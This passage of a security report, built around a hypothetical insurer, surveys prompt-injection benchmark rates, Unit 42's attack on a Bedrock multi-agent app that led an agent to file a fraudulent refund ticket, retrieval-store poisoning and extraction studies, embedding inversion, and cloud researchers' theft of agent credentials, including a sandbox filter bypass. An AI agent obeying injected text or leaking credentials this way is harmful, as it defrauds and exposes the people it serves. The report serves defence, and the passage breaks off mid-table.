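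The 8.5% for Astra and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon may not be comparable either, because the tracker now uses version 2.0 of Gray Swan's benchmark, which may contain different attacks. The rankings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Gemini 4 has since taken the lead on the tracker, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

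The gap between the top and bottom of the tracker is too large for such details to explain. The worst performers have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company that deploys one from a model catalogue on machines it rents has to supply any safeguards itself. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on injection.

### One attempt and many

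An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table also shows the formula's results for OpenAI's per-attempt rates.

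| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 3% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 35% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 44% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If a single attempt succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs roughly 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That is about 18 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 330 against GPT-6 Astra. Better training has increased the number of attempts needed, but an attacker can still use a script to send 330 messages through an unguarded chat window in an afternoon.

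Because of this compounding, a success rate per attempt means something very different from a success rate per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reported that adaptive attackers had a 0.41% success rate in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the share of attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success within 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, attackers in that test almost never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

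The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th try and practically all by the 200th. The actual figure after 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

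The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts per task will compromise 63% of tasks. The actual share is only 43%, and it can never exceed 50%. When difficulty varies between tasks and attempts on each task are independent, using the average rate in the formula overstates the share of tasks compromised. This is only mildly reassuring for the insurer, since an attacker will look for the easier tasks.

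Repeated prompt injection attempts aren't independent. A person who reads the assistant's refusals can improve the next attempt, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first. Sending the same text a hundred times may add little, because a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again. Attempts against different companies aren't independent either, because wording that works on one insurer's assistant has a good chance of working on another's if both rent the same model.

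The insurer can also limit n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. The plumber gets one attempt per invoice, and someone would probably notice many invoices for the same kitchen. A logged-in customer can make far more attempts through the chat, unless the insurer caps failed requests or suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger the guardrail.

### Unit 42's test on Amazon Bedrock

Most benchmarks test a model inside the researchers' own software, but Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a 2026 test of an application running on a cloud company's agent service. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against prompt injection.

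The researchers tested a sample application that AWS publishes for training, an energy-management system built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. A supervisor agent takes the user's request and divides the work among three other agents, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and shift demand away from peak hours. Bedrock can also put a router in front of the supervisor to send simple requests straight to the right agent, and they tested the system with and without it. Every agent ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. Bedrock Guardrails and the optional step that checks requests beforehand were both turned off. The researchers used their own accounts and acted as an ordinary user typing into the chat window, so they tested direct injection rather than injection through a hostile document.

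The researchers first found out how the application routed requests and what the other agents did, then got instructions to an agent of their choice. The default prompt tells the supervisor not to reveal its tools or the other agents, but the supervisor still described the agents' duties in general terms. The solar-panel agent paraphrased its own instructions, and the peak-load agent described its tools in detail, including the inputs each required.

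Finally, the researchers got the solar-panel agent to file a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund and free credits. The agent was supposed to open tickets only for panel faults that it couldn't resolve automatically. Its log showed that it had passed the researchers' content to the ticket tool unchanged. In a real company, an employee might reject the request, but a second program that acts on every ticket without checking it would pay. This is another confused deputy problem, because the ticket tool accepted the agent's authority for a request that came from the user.

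Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. When the researchers switched on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, as AWS had suggested, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. Amazon's security team worked with them and confirmed that the guardrail and the preliminary check both block these attacks when customers configure them properly.

Unit 42's work is a good reason to switch the guardrail on, but weak evidence about how much the guardrail will stop. Unit 42 showed that certain attacks were possible but did not report how often they worked. It also developed them on an application without a guardrail, so they did not have to get past one. Attackers who keep adapting to a defence generally do better than a fixed set of attacks. Those who adapted to PIPETTE's models over around 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots.

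### False alarms

Unit 42 did not report how many ordinary requests the guardrail would have blocked, a number that affects customers' daily use. If the insurer's assistant received 100,000 messages a month, 20 of them attacks, a guardrail that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would catch 19 attacks and flag about 1,000 innocent messages. About 98% of its alarms would be false. These figures are hypothetical, but most alarms will be false whenever attacks are rare. Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop one more attack a month without reducing the number of false alarms.

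Some innocent text is also hard to tell from an attack. Invoices contain many instructions, including where to send money and by when. A customer may also have a legitimate reason to send the assistant hostile text, such as pasting in a scam letter to ask whether it is real.

A guardrail that discards everything it flags can prevent an agent from completing a user's task, even when it correctly detects an attack. In one comparison on AgentDojo, PromptGuard, a detector that works this way, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But it removed the whole email or document each time, including information the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack. Training may avoid some of this loss. One of PIPETTE's models finished 64.95% of tasks when no attack was present, slightly more than the 61.86% it finished before training.

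The insurer can make false alarms less disruptive by restricting what the assistant can do instead of blocking the flagged message. If a flag only stops the assistant from issuing refunds for the rest of the conversation, a wrongly flagged customer can still ask about her deductible. Blocking makes more sense when the message would trigger something expensive. Guardrails only estimate whether text is hostile, so they can't offer the kind of guarantee that comes from designs that keep outside text away from the planning model.

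### From laboratory rates to real exposure

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts across its test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. The risk in production could be lower or higher than the percentages suggest. Test designers pick difficult attacks and make sure the agent reads them, whereas a poisoned document in a retrieval store may never come up in a search. But a determined attacker can study one company's assistant for weeks, and some attacks on these services bypass the model.

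Short, simple test tasks may also make models look more secure than they are. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% on Gray Swan's tracker. Testing long tasks is still sensible, because an agent reads more outside text the longer it works.

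Safeguards also make the results harder to compare. Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled, and Anthropic's safeguards cut the 200-attempt figure for Opus 4.6 by about 21 percentage points. A company that rents a model through a cloud platform should check whether it gets the same safeguards as the tested version or has to supply its own.

No developer expects the rate to reach zero soon, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The insurer therefore has to estimate how many hostile texts will reach the assistant and what each success would cost, because controlled tests measure neither. Suppose 50 hostile invoices arrive in a year, each an independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 10% at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% and 85% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, which would produce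 about two successes on average. If each success yields a single refund, capped at $500, attacks on the older model would cost the insurer less than $1,000 in an average year. If the assistant could also export the claims database, a single success could expose every customer's data, and even Astra's 10% would be too high.

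## Experiments on retrieval stores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves passages from a document store and a model generates an answer from them. A hostile document in the store, such as an invoice, can mislead the assistant only if a search retrieves it. The same search determines which confidential documents reach which people, so experiments on retrieval stores cover both false answers and leaks.

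### How the store finds a passage

The software that splits the insurer's documents keeps passages short so that a search can return the clause on deductibles rather than the whole policy. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose passages of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after trying several lengths.

An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers with a fixed length. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers whether the passage is a short sentence or a long paragraph. The store keeps each vector, usually beside the passage's text, and builds an index for searching. Some stores also index the words, which helps with exact terms such as policy numbers.

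When someone asks a question, the store compares the question's vector q with the vector c of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The store returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is usually between three and five in the experiments below. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list.

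The formula takes no account of who asked the question, who wrote the passage or whether the passage is true.

### How a payroll file loses its access rights

Suppose the insurer keeps its policy documents and staff manuals on a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The site also holds a salary spreadsheet, in a folder that only payroll staff can open. The insurer connects the site to a retrieval store for a staff assistant. The connector signs in under its own identity, which can read the whole site, and copies the text of every file. The list of people allowed to open the spreadsheet stays in SharePoint unless the connector copies it too.

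A claims handler asks the assistant when senior adjusters have their pay reviews. The store fetches the three closest passages. The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Who can open it in SharePoint | Similarity | Fetched without a filter | Fetched with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll row for one senior adjuster, with salary, bank account and review date | Payroll | 0.82 | Yes | No |
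| Payroll row for another senior adjuster | Payroll | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| Staff handbook on annual pay reviews | All staff | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims manual on reviewing an adjuster's report | All staff | 0.49 | No | Yes |
| Policy clause on visits by an adjuster | All staff | 0.46 | No | Yes |

Without a filter, the prompt contains two colleagues' salaries and bank details, and the model may well quote them in reply to an innocent question. With a permission filter, the store first sets aside everything the handler u may not open, then ranks what remains:

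the k highest values of sim(q, c), among passages c where u is on the allow list and not on the deny list.

Filtering out forbidden passages before the search works better than filtering them out afterwards. With the filter applied first, the user gets the handbook's answer and two irrelevant passages. If the software fetched three passages and then removed the forbidden ones, only one would be left, and a question whose closest matches were all payroll rows would get none. A filter on the finished answer runs after the model has received the salaries and can paraphrase them.

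AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes how Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base filters documents by user permissions. The store copies allow and deny lists along with the documents. For SharePoint, Google Drive and several other sources, it also checks with the source at query time whether the user still has access to each candidate document. If a check fails or times out, the store withholds the document. AWS calls the feature filtering and "not a security boundary", because the store accepts whatever identity the customer's application gives it. If the application lets users type in their own email address, a user could enter someone else's and retrieve documents that only that person should see.

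Rights can still go missing in several places:

- **Storage without document permissions.** Files in S3, Amazon's general-purpose storage, have no document permissions for the connector to copy, as AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains. The customer has to write the lists by hand and keep them current.
- **Old group lists.** If a payroll clerk moves to claims, the store treats the clerk as payroll staff until the next synchronisation. The live check with SharePoint would catch this, but S3 has no live check.
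- **Recycled addresses.** The store identifies people by email address. A new employee who inherits a former payroll manager's address may inherit the manager's access as well.
- **A source with the filter off.** One unfiltered source in a knowledge base still returns everything to everyone, even if the other sources filter correctly, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a practitioner's blog.

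Customers often have to turn on document-level access controls themselves. Microsoft filters results by the user's Entra identity for files in its Data Lake storage only if the customer enables the option. Amazon Quick did not have document-level controls for Google Drive until April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026).

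### Planting documents to change answers

The payroll leak can happen without an attacker, but changing the assistant's answers requires write access to a source that the store reads. At the insurer, anyone who can send in an invoice has that access. If the store also crawls the web, so does anyone who can edit a page it crawls.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search has to fetch it for the chosen question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. They planted five short texts for each target question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages, and tested 100 questions per collection. Their attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer for 91–99% of the questions.

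The size of the collections gave little protection, because millions of passages on other subjects don't outrank five planted passages written for one question. The search also returned exactly five passages, so the planted ones could make up all the results. The attack's success rate fell when the search returned more than five.

The planted texts state something false and don't need to contain any instruction. For example, a document that says burst-pipe claims have no deductible could lead the assistant to promise this to customers, and a guardrail that scans for commands would be unlikely to flag it.

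Zou and colleagues' collections consisted of short texts that were stored whole. Real systems split documents and often rerank the resulting passages, and two teams tested how this affects planted text. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the older attack mostly failed because splitting scattered its parts and the reranker gave higher ranks to passages that answered the question by themselves. They then designed an attack for such systems, using open models similar to the victim's reranker. Hu and colleagues gave their attacker no knowledge of the system and only one planted text per question, averaging about 31 words.

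| Study | Attack and model | Processing or defence | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG, GPT-4o | Search only | 88% |
| Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG, GPT-4o | Splitting and reranking | 13% |
| Nie and colleagues | Their own, GPT-4o | Splitting and reranking | 92% |
| Nie and colleagues | Their own, GPT-4o | The same, plus one of four published defences | 69–84% |
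| Hu and colleagues | Their own, Llama 3 8B | Splitting | 88% |
| Hu and colleagues | Their own, Llama 3 8B | Splitting and reranking | 78% |
| Hu and colleagues | Their own, Llama 3 8B | Splitting, with question and passages reworded | 73% |

An insurer that tested its store only with the 2024 attack would wrongly conclude that the store was fairly safe. Adding keyword search can also make a store look safer than it is. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in a store of 67,941 posts from a security forum. In 50 attacks, vector search fetched both documents of a pair 38% of the time, and a combination of keyword and vector search never did. When the attacker wrote the documents for both kinds of search, the combined search fetched both in 20% to 44% of attacks.

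Other defences look for planted passages after the search. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on planted texts resembling each other. Its filter fetches ten passages instead of five, groups similar ones, and discards one suspicious group. It is more likely to discard a group that is large, tightly packed and close to the question. With five planted texts per question, six models including GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 0% to 20% of cases. The filter wrongly removed up to 10% of genuine passages. Insurance documents repeat the same clauses with small changes, so it might wrongly remove the insurer's own passages more often. The filter also ignores groups smaller than three, so it would normally let Hu and colleagues' single text through.

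Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector with the opposite weakness. It flags unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when one of the five fetched passages was planted, but none when all five were. An insurer could run both filters, though an attacker who planted two texts might get past them.

Success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. Many, including Zou, Hu and Jiao and their colleagues, count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, a defence called TrustRAG left that count unchanged at 60 out of 100, because it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others. When another model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with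 it. Dahal and Xiong checked the 20 new cases by hand and confirmed only six as successful attacks. The other responses mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. Such responses may also account for some of the 69–84% success rates that Nie and colleagues report for defended systems.

*RAGuard* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in any defended configuration on one standard collection. It assumes that the correct document is in the store and doesn't cover attackers who flood the store with irrelevant text to crowd out the right passages.

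These tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. A newer model may do better on public facts, since it can compare a planted passage with what it learned in training. Such a comparison won't help with the deductible on a particular policy, which the model can get only from the store.

### Recovering text from stored vectors

Software can often recover text from its embedding vector, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Some companies store vectors instead of text to reduce the personal data they hold, assuming that nobody can read a list of 1,536 numbers. Morris and colleagues trained one model on pairs of texts and vectors to guess the text behind a vector. Their software converts the guess into a vector, and a second model revises the guess using the difference between that vector and the target. After repeated corrections, their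 best set-up recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. They also recovered full names from clinical notes.

The attacker must have a copy of the vectors, know which embedding model produced them, and be able to run that model on their own texts. Running the model is easy when it is a commercial service. Getting the copy is harder, and might involve a stolen backup or a cloud identity with too many permissions.

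In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on two newer commercial embedding models and an older open one. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (older, open) |
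|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The lower figures don't mean that newer embedding models are safer than those of 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction and a narrow search. An attacker who used more rounds and a wider search might recover more. But the health-related texts were prompts like "what are the symptoms of", whose repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess, and none came from patient records. All the texts were also much shorter than a typical stored passage.

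Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure whether reconstructions get names and salaries right, which is what matters for the payroll file. Their inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were generally close in meaning to the originals. That would be enough to reveal that a passage was about someone's cancer treatment, but perhaps not to identify the patient.

Training the two models for OpenAI's vectors took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. Once trained, the models work on vectors that any company produces with the same embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the key meaning of a text without separate training for each embedding model.

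Someone who copies an entire store usually gets the text as well as the vectors, since the software needs the text to build prompts. Recovering text from vectors matters most when the vectors are sent without it, for example to an outside search provider or into a cache. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) considers adding noise to the vectors as a defence. However, noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction may also make the search unreliable.

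### Drawing out passages through the chat window

An attacker with no access to the sources or the vectors can still extract some of a store's contents by asking questions. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) built test systems on medical conversations, corporate emails from Enron and synthetic financial documents, then sent each one 250 questions. The attack software estimated from the answers which topics the store covered, and steered later questions towards unexplored topics. With a small Llama 2 model and the medical store, it extracted 574 different passages, against 445 for the best earlier method. On the email store, 86.4% of questions revealed at least one piece of personal information, such as a phone number.

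The questions looked ordinary, but each carried an added command to reproduce the fetched text. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide such messages into the same two parts, one aimed at the search and the other at the model. They describe four defences:

- A classifier rejects messages that ask for copying.
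- The store ignores passages whose similarity falls below a threshold.
- A standing instruction tells the model not to reveal raw text.
- The model summarises the passages instead of quoting them.

A strict threshold also removes passages that honest users need, and a summary can still contain the private fact. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen2 and GPT-4, which are all old models now. The added command would probably work less often on newer models, which resist injected commands much better.

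Some leaks happen without an injected command. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that, when asked about the side effects of radiation therapy, includes an identifiable patient's details in its answer. The payroll leak is of this kind. In *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), an attacker asks a few specific factual questions to find out whether a particular document is in the store. Precise answers suggest that it is, while refusals or invented details suggest that it isn't. A claimant could use this method to try to learn whether the insurer has opened a fraud file on him. A model that is good at ignoring injected commands would still answer these questions, because they contain no commands.

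### Varonis and the connector's credentials

*Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, a talk by Parizer and Peleg (2026), two researchers from the security company Varonis, included the topic "Leaking Knowledge Base Secrets." The secrets are the credentials that a Bedrock knowledge base uses to sign in to SharePoint, rather than confidential documents. The customer stores these credentials in its AWS account, where the knowledge base's role can read them.

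In one case study, a company's agent searches SharePoint documents through a knowledge base and reaches its model through LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The attacker enters through the software supply chain, finds a role with more permissions than it needs, and uses it to read the SharePoint credentials and then access SharePoint itself. The attack doesn't involve the model, so neither a guardrail nor a better-trained model would prevent it.

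A permission filter wouldn't stop an attacker who has stolen the connector's credentials either, since the attacker no longer goes through the store. AWS's SharePoint connector uses application-level permissions when it copies and checks access lists. Those permissions belong to the connector rather than to any employee, so the attacker could open the payroll spreadsheet even if the filter hid it from everyone outside payroll.

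Parizer and Peleg report no measurements, so their work shows that the route is possible but not how many companies have left it open. They recommend least privilege and a rule on the secret itself that explicitly denies access. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any overly broad permission that someone grants later.

### Which attacks each defence leaves open

The insurer can filter by permission, vet its sources, encrypt the store and redact documents before indexing them. The table shows how these four defences apply to the three kinds of experiment.

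| Defence | Planted documents | Copied vectors | Questions through the chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filter | Still works on anyone allowed to read the planted document | No protection | Stops access to passages the user may not read |
| Source vetting | Stops some outsiders, but not insiders or plausible falsehoods | No protection | No protection |
| Encryption | No protection | Protects stolen disks and backups, but not data that the attacker's identity may decrypt | No protection |
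| Redaction before indexing | No protection | Protects the removed details only | Protects the removed details only |

Permission filters are the most effective defense against extraction. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, any question could fetch any passage. If the insurer's store applied each customer's permissions, 250 clever questions from one customer could extract only that customer's claims and documents meant for all customers. The filter also ensures that an invoice planted in one claim file can mislead only people allowed to read that file, although a page planted in the general policy collection can still mislead everyone.

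The insurer can vet sources most easily for the general collection, by accepting only documents that a named employee has approved. But it has to accept invoices from plumbers, and it can't rely on clumsy writing to identify malicious ones, because Hu and colleagues trained their system to produce short, fluent text. Storing outsiders' documents separately and never using them to answer questions about policy terms would protect the insurer better than trying to judge each document.

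Encryption doesn't protect the stored text if someone with permission to decrypt it helps the attacker, knowingly or not. The store itself must decrypt passages to put them in a prompt, so it also decrypts passages that an attacker has planted or requested. If the insurer encrypts the text but leaves the vectors readable, an attacker may still be able to recover the text from the vectors.

Redaction is the only one of the four measures that still protects a detail after someone has copied the entire store, because the store never contained it. The assistant can't use the redacted detail either, and software that looks for names and account numbers will miss some. A payroll row without a name may still identify the only senior adjuster in a small office. The original spreadsheet also remains in SharePoint, where anyone with the connector's credentials can open it.

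## Researchers' demonstrations: agents with too many permissions

Agents get excess permissions in much the same way as a SharePoint connector that can open the payroll spreadsheet because somebody gave it read access to the whole site. The cloud provider is often responsible because it chose a broad default role so that new agents would work on the first attempt. Security researchers test these defaults by building an agent in their own cloud account, acting as an attacker who already controls it, and recording what its identity can access.

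These demonstrations show how much damage a compromise could cause, but not how likely one is. They need less repetition than injection tests because a role either includes a permission or doesn't, while a model may resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. One successful run shows that every customer with the same setting has the same exposure, though only surveys can show how many customers have kept that setting.

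In the earlier notation, where P(x) is the set of things identity x may do, an attacker who takes control of a role gains

P(role) \ P(attacker),

the actions that the role may perform and the attacker previously could not. If that set is empty, the attacker has gained nothing, however alarming the demonstration looks. Most of the researchers below work for companies that sell tools for finding such problems, so it helps to hold each claim to this measure.

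### Google's shared service agent

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described an agent that its researchers had built with Google's Agent Development Kit and deployed on Vertex AI Agent Engine (now Agent Runtime). They gave the agent a tool that requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service and returned them in the agent's reply. The researchers had written the hostile tool themselves, so they didn't need prompt injection. A company might deploy such a tool by accident if it downloaded a ready-made agent that contained malware.

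The credentials belonged to a service agent that Google had attached by default. The researchers could use them to list every storage bucket in their project and read every file. The storage permissions they found would let an attacker copy files but not change or delete them. If the insurer kept policy documents, claim photographs and a payroll export in three buckets of one project, its claims assistant could read all three, though it needs only the policy documents.

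The same credentials also let the researchers into private repositories on Google's side of the service, which an ordinary user account could not open. These repositories held container images, the packaged software from which Google starts an agent's machine. The researchers downloaded several images and found the names of others they hadn't known about. They also read deployment files in the Google-run project that hosted their agent. One file named a restricted internal bucket, but Google's access rules kept them out of it.

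Copies of Google's software would mainly help an attacker look for further flaws. Altering an image would be much worse, because it could affect other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that the service agent is stopped from changing production images by controls that nobody can override. Unit 42 does not report testing this.

Unit 42 had a further complaint about OAuth scopes, the list of Google interfaces with which a token will work. A request succeeds only if the token's scopes cover the interface and the identity also has permission for the data:

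P(token) = P(identity) ∩ scopes.

The agent's default scopes, which customers could not edit, included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Even so, the token could not open anyone's email, because Google does not give the service agent permission for Workspace data by default. That missing permission was the only barrier, so if an administrator later gave the service agent access to a shared drive, the scopes would not block that access.

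Google responded by documenting more explicitly which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. It mainly advised customers to "bring your own service account", which means replacing the default identity with one whose permissions they choose.

### Other routes to Google's service agents

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), researchers at the security company XM Cyber, had already examined how little access an attacker would need. *Double Agent*, published in January, describes two routes of attack.

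The first attack starts with permission to update an existing agent. The researchers hid code in a currency-conversion tool. The deployment process normally collects new code from a storage bucket, but it accepted a public bucket from any account, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project. When somebody used the tool, the code gave the researchers control of the agent's machine and access to the service agent's credentials, which allowed them to read stored files, all chat sessions and the agents' saved memories.

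The second route requires even less access to begin with. It uses Ray on Vertex AI, which runs large computing jobs on a cluster of machines. A person with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a command line on the main machine, with full administrator rights. From there, they could get credentials from the metadata service for another identity, the Custom Code Service Agent. Those credentials let them write to storage buckets and to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

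The Custom Code Service Agent's role included permission to issue credentials for other service accounts, which could have given an attacker much more access. The attempt to use that permission failed because the token's scopes did not cover the necessary interface.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that both services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to consider a fix. The reply is easier to accept for the first route than for the second. Anyone who can replace an agent's code can presumably change what it does, so an administrator might reasonably treat that permission as powerful, but few would expect a role called Viewer to include full control of a machine.

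Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) had already shown the risk of the Custom Code Service Agent's permissions. The researchers started with permission to create a custom training job, which runs the customer's own code to adjust a model. The job ran as that service agent, so they could create, read, change and delete files in every storage bucket in the project and access every BigQuery table.

In ModeLeak's other finding, the researchers deployed a poisoned model whose code ran under an identity with read-only access to the Google-run project hosting the customer's models. This access let them copy every other deployed model in their test project. They also copied adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model, although Google's console had no working export button for those models. If an insurer had fine-tuned a model on old claims, an attacker could have obtained any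 claims data the adapter had retained.

Google fixed both ModeLeak vulnerabilities, but in 2026 XM Cyber reached the same service agent by another route, through Ray. Google Cloud still runs custom training jobs under this agent unless the customer chooses another account. For deployed models, Google now tells customers to rely on the default identity only for reading the model's own files.

According to an August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a new agent still runs under the shared service agent unless the customer selects something else. Google recommends Agent Identity instead, whose starting permissions cover model calls, basic logging, and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Customers who keep the shared default can check Google's permissions reference to see whether its role still includes the storage access that Unit 42 and XM Cyber used.

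### Amazon's starter roles

AWS's starter toolkit let developers set up an AgentCore agent with a few commands. It created the machine, a memory store for conversations, a repository for the agent's container image, and an execution role if the developer didn't supply one. Unit 42 examined that role and in April 2026 named what it found "Agent God Mode".

The role's policies used wildcards. In an AWS policy, an asterisk in the resource field covers every resource of that type, so a permission meant for an agent's own memory store applied to all memory stores in the account. Unit 42 combined several such permissions, starting from an agent it already controlled:

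1. The agent's role could download any container image in the account, including images that had nothing to do with AI.
2. The image of a second agent contained its software and a settings file, and that file held the identifier of the second agent's memory store.
3. With the identifier, the first agent could read the second agent's conversations or write false entries into them.

Without the first step, an attacker would have had to guess the identifier. The role checked only that identifier, which was never meant to be a password.

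Suppose the insurer also runs a small agent that answers staff questions about parking. Nobody has reviewed it closely, because it holds no customer data. If the toolkit created the parking agent's role, an attacker who took over that agent could read the claims assistant's conversations with customers. The attacker could also add a note to the assistant's memory that a certain customer is owed a refund, and the assistant might act on it days later.

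The same role could call any other agent and run code in any code interpreter in the account. The parking agent could therefore send a refund request directly to the claims assistant. The request would fail if the assistant's refund tool required a customer's token, but would succeed if the tool checked only the assistant's role.

Unit 42 reported these findings to AWS on November 17, 2025. AWS replied that the roles the toolkit creates automatically do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to the documentation. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, by the security company Mitigant, later re-examined the attack and traced it to the same wildcards.

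AWS's answer is correct, but it depends on developers later replacing a role that already works. According to Microsoft (2026), one common mistake with agents is that a team grants a broad role to get a pilot running and never narrows it.

AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. The advantages AWS lists include support for more software frameworks and built-in testing, but not narrower roles, so customers still need to read the role that comes with their agent. In a June 2026 copy of AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the sample policy for an execution role still allows the agent to download images from every repository in the account. The policy grants no access to memory stores or code interpreters, so it would permit the first step of Unit 42's chain but not the last. An earlier example in the same guide, intended for production, is better because it limits the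 agent to one named repository and two named models.

### Running code under another role

Agent God Mode starts from a compromised agent. Other researchers instead examined which agents' roles a person or program with ordinary AWS credentials could use.

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* examined code interpreters soon after AWS previewed them. Any identity with the right permission can start a session and submit code, although AWS presents the interpreters as tools for agents. A junior analyst who is allowed to use an interpreter with an execution role can therefore do whatever that role permits, without involving an agent or a model.

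AgentCore's sandbox mode cuts the interpreter off from the public internet. Code in the sandbox could still reach Amazon's S3 storage but not most other AWS services. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that this protection was weak. The metadata service was still reachable from inside the sandbox, and the researchers easily bypassed a filter that rejected requests containing certain fixed strings. They retrieved the role's credentials and used them from their own computer, where the sandbox's network limits did not apply. Unit 42 separately found a way to smuggle data out of the sandbox through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Sonrai's researchers did not need this method because the interpreter returned the credentials as output.

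AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the permissions of the interpreter's role. It then published its warning about the metadata service, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* extended the search to all four kinds of AgentCore machine that can have an execution role. These are the Runtime, the code interpreter, the Harness (which adds a ready-made agent on top of the Runtime) and the custom browser (which an agent uses to visit websites).

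| AgentCore component | What an attacker must be able to do | Is a role compulsory? | Record of what the attacker ran |
|---|---|---|---|
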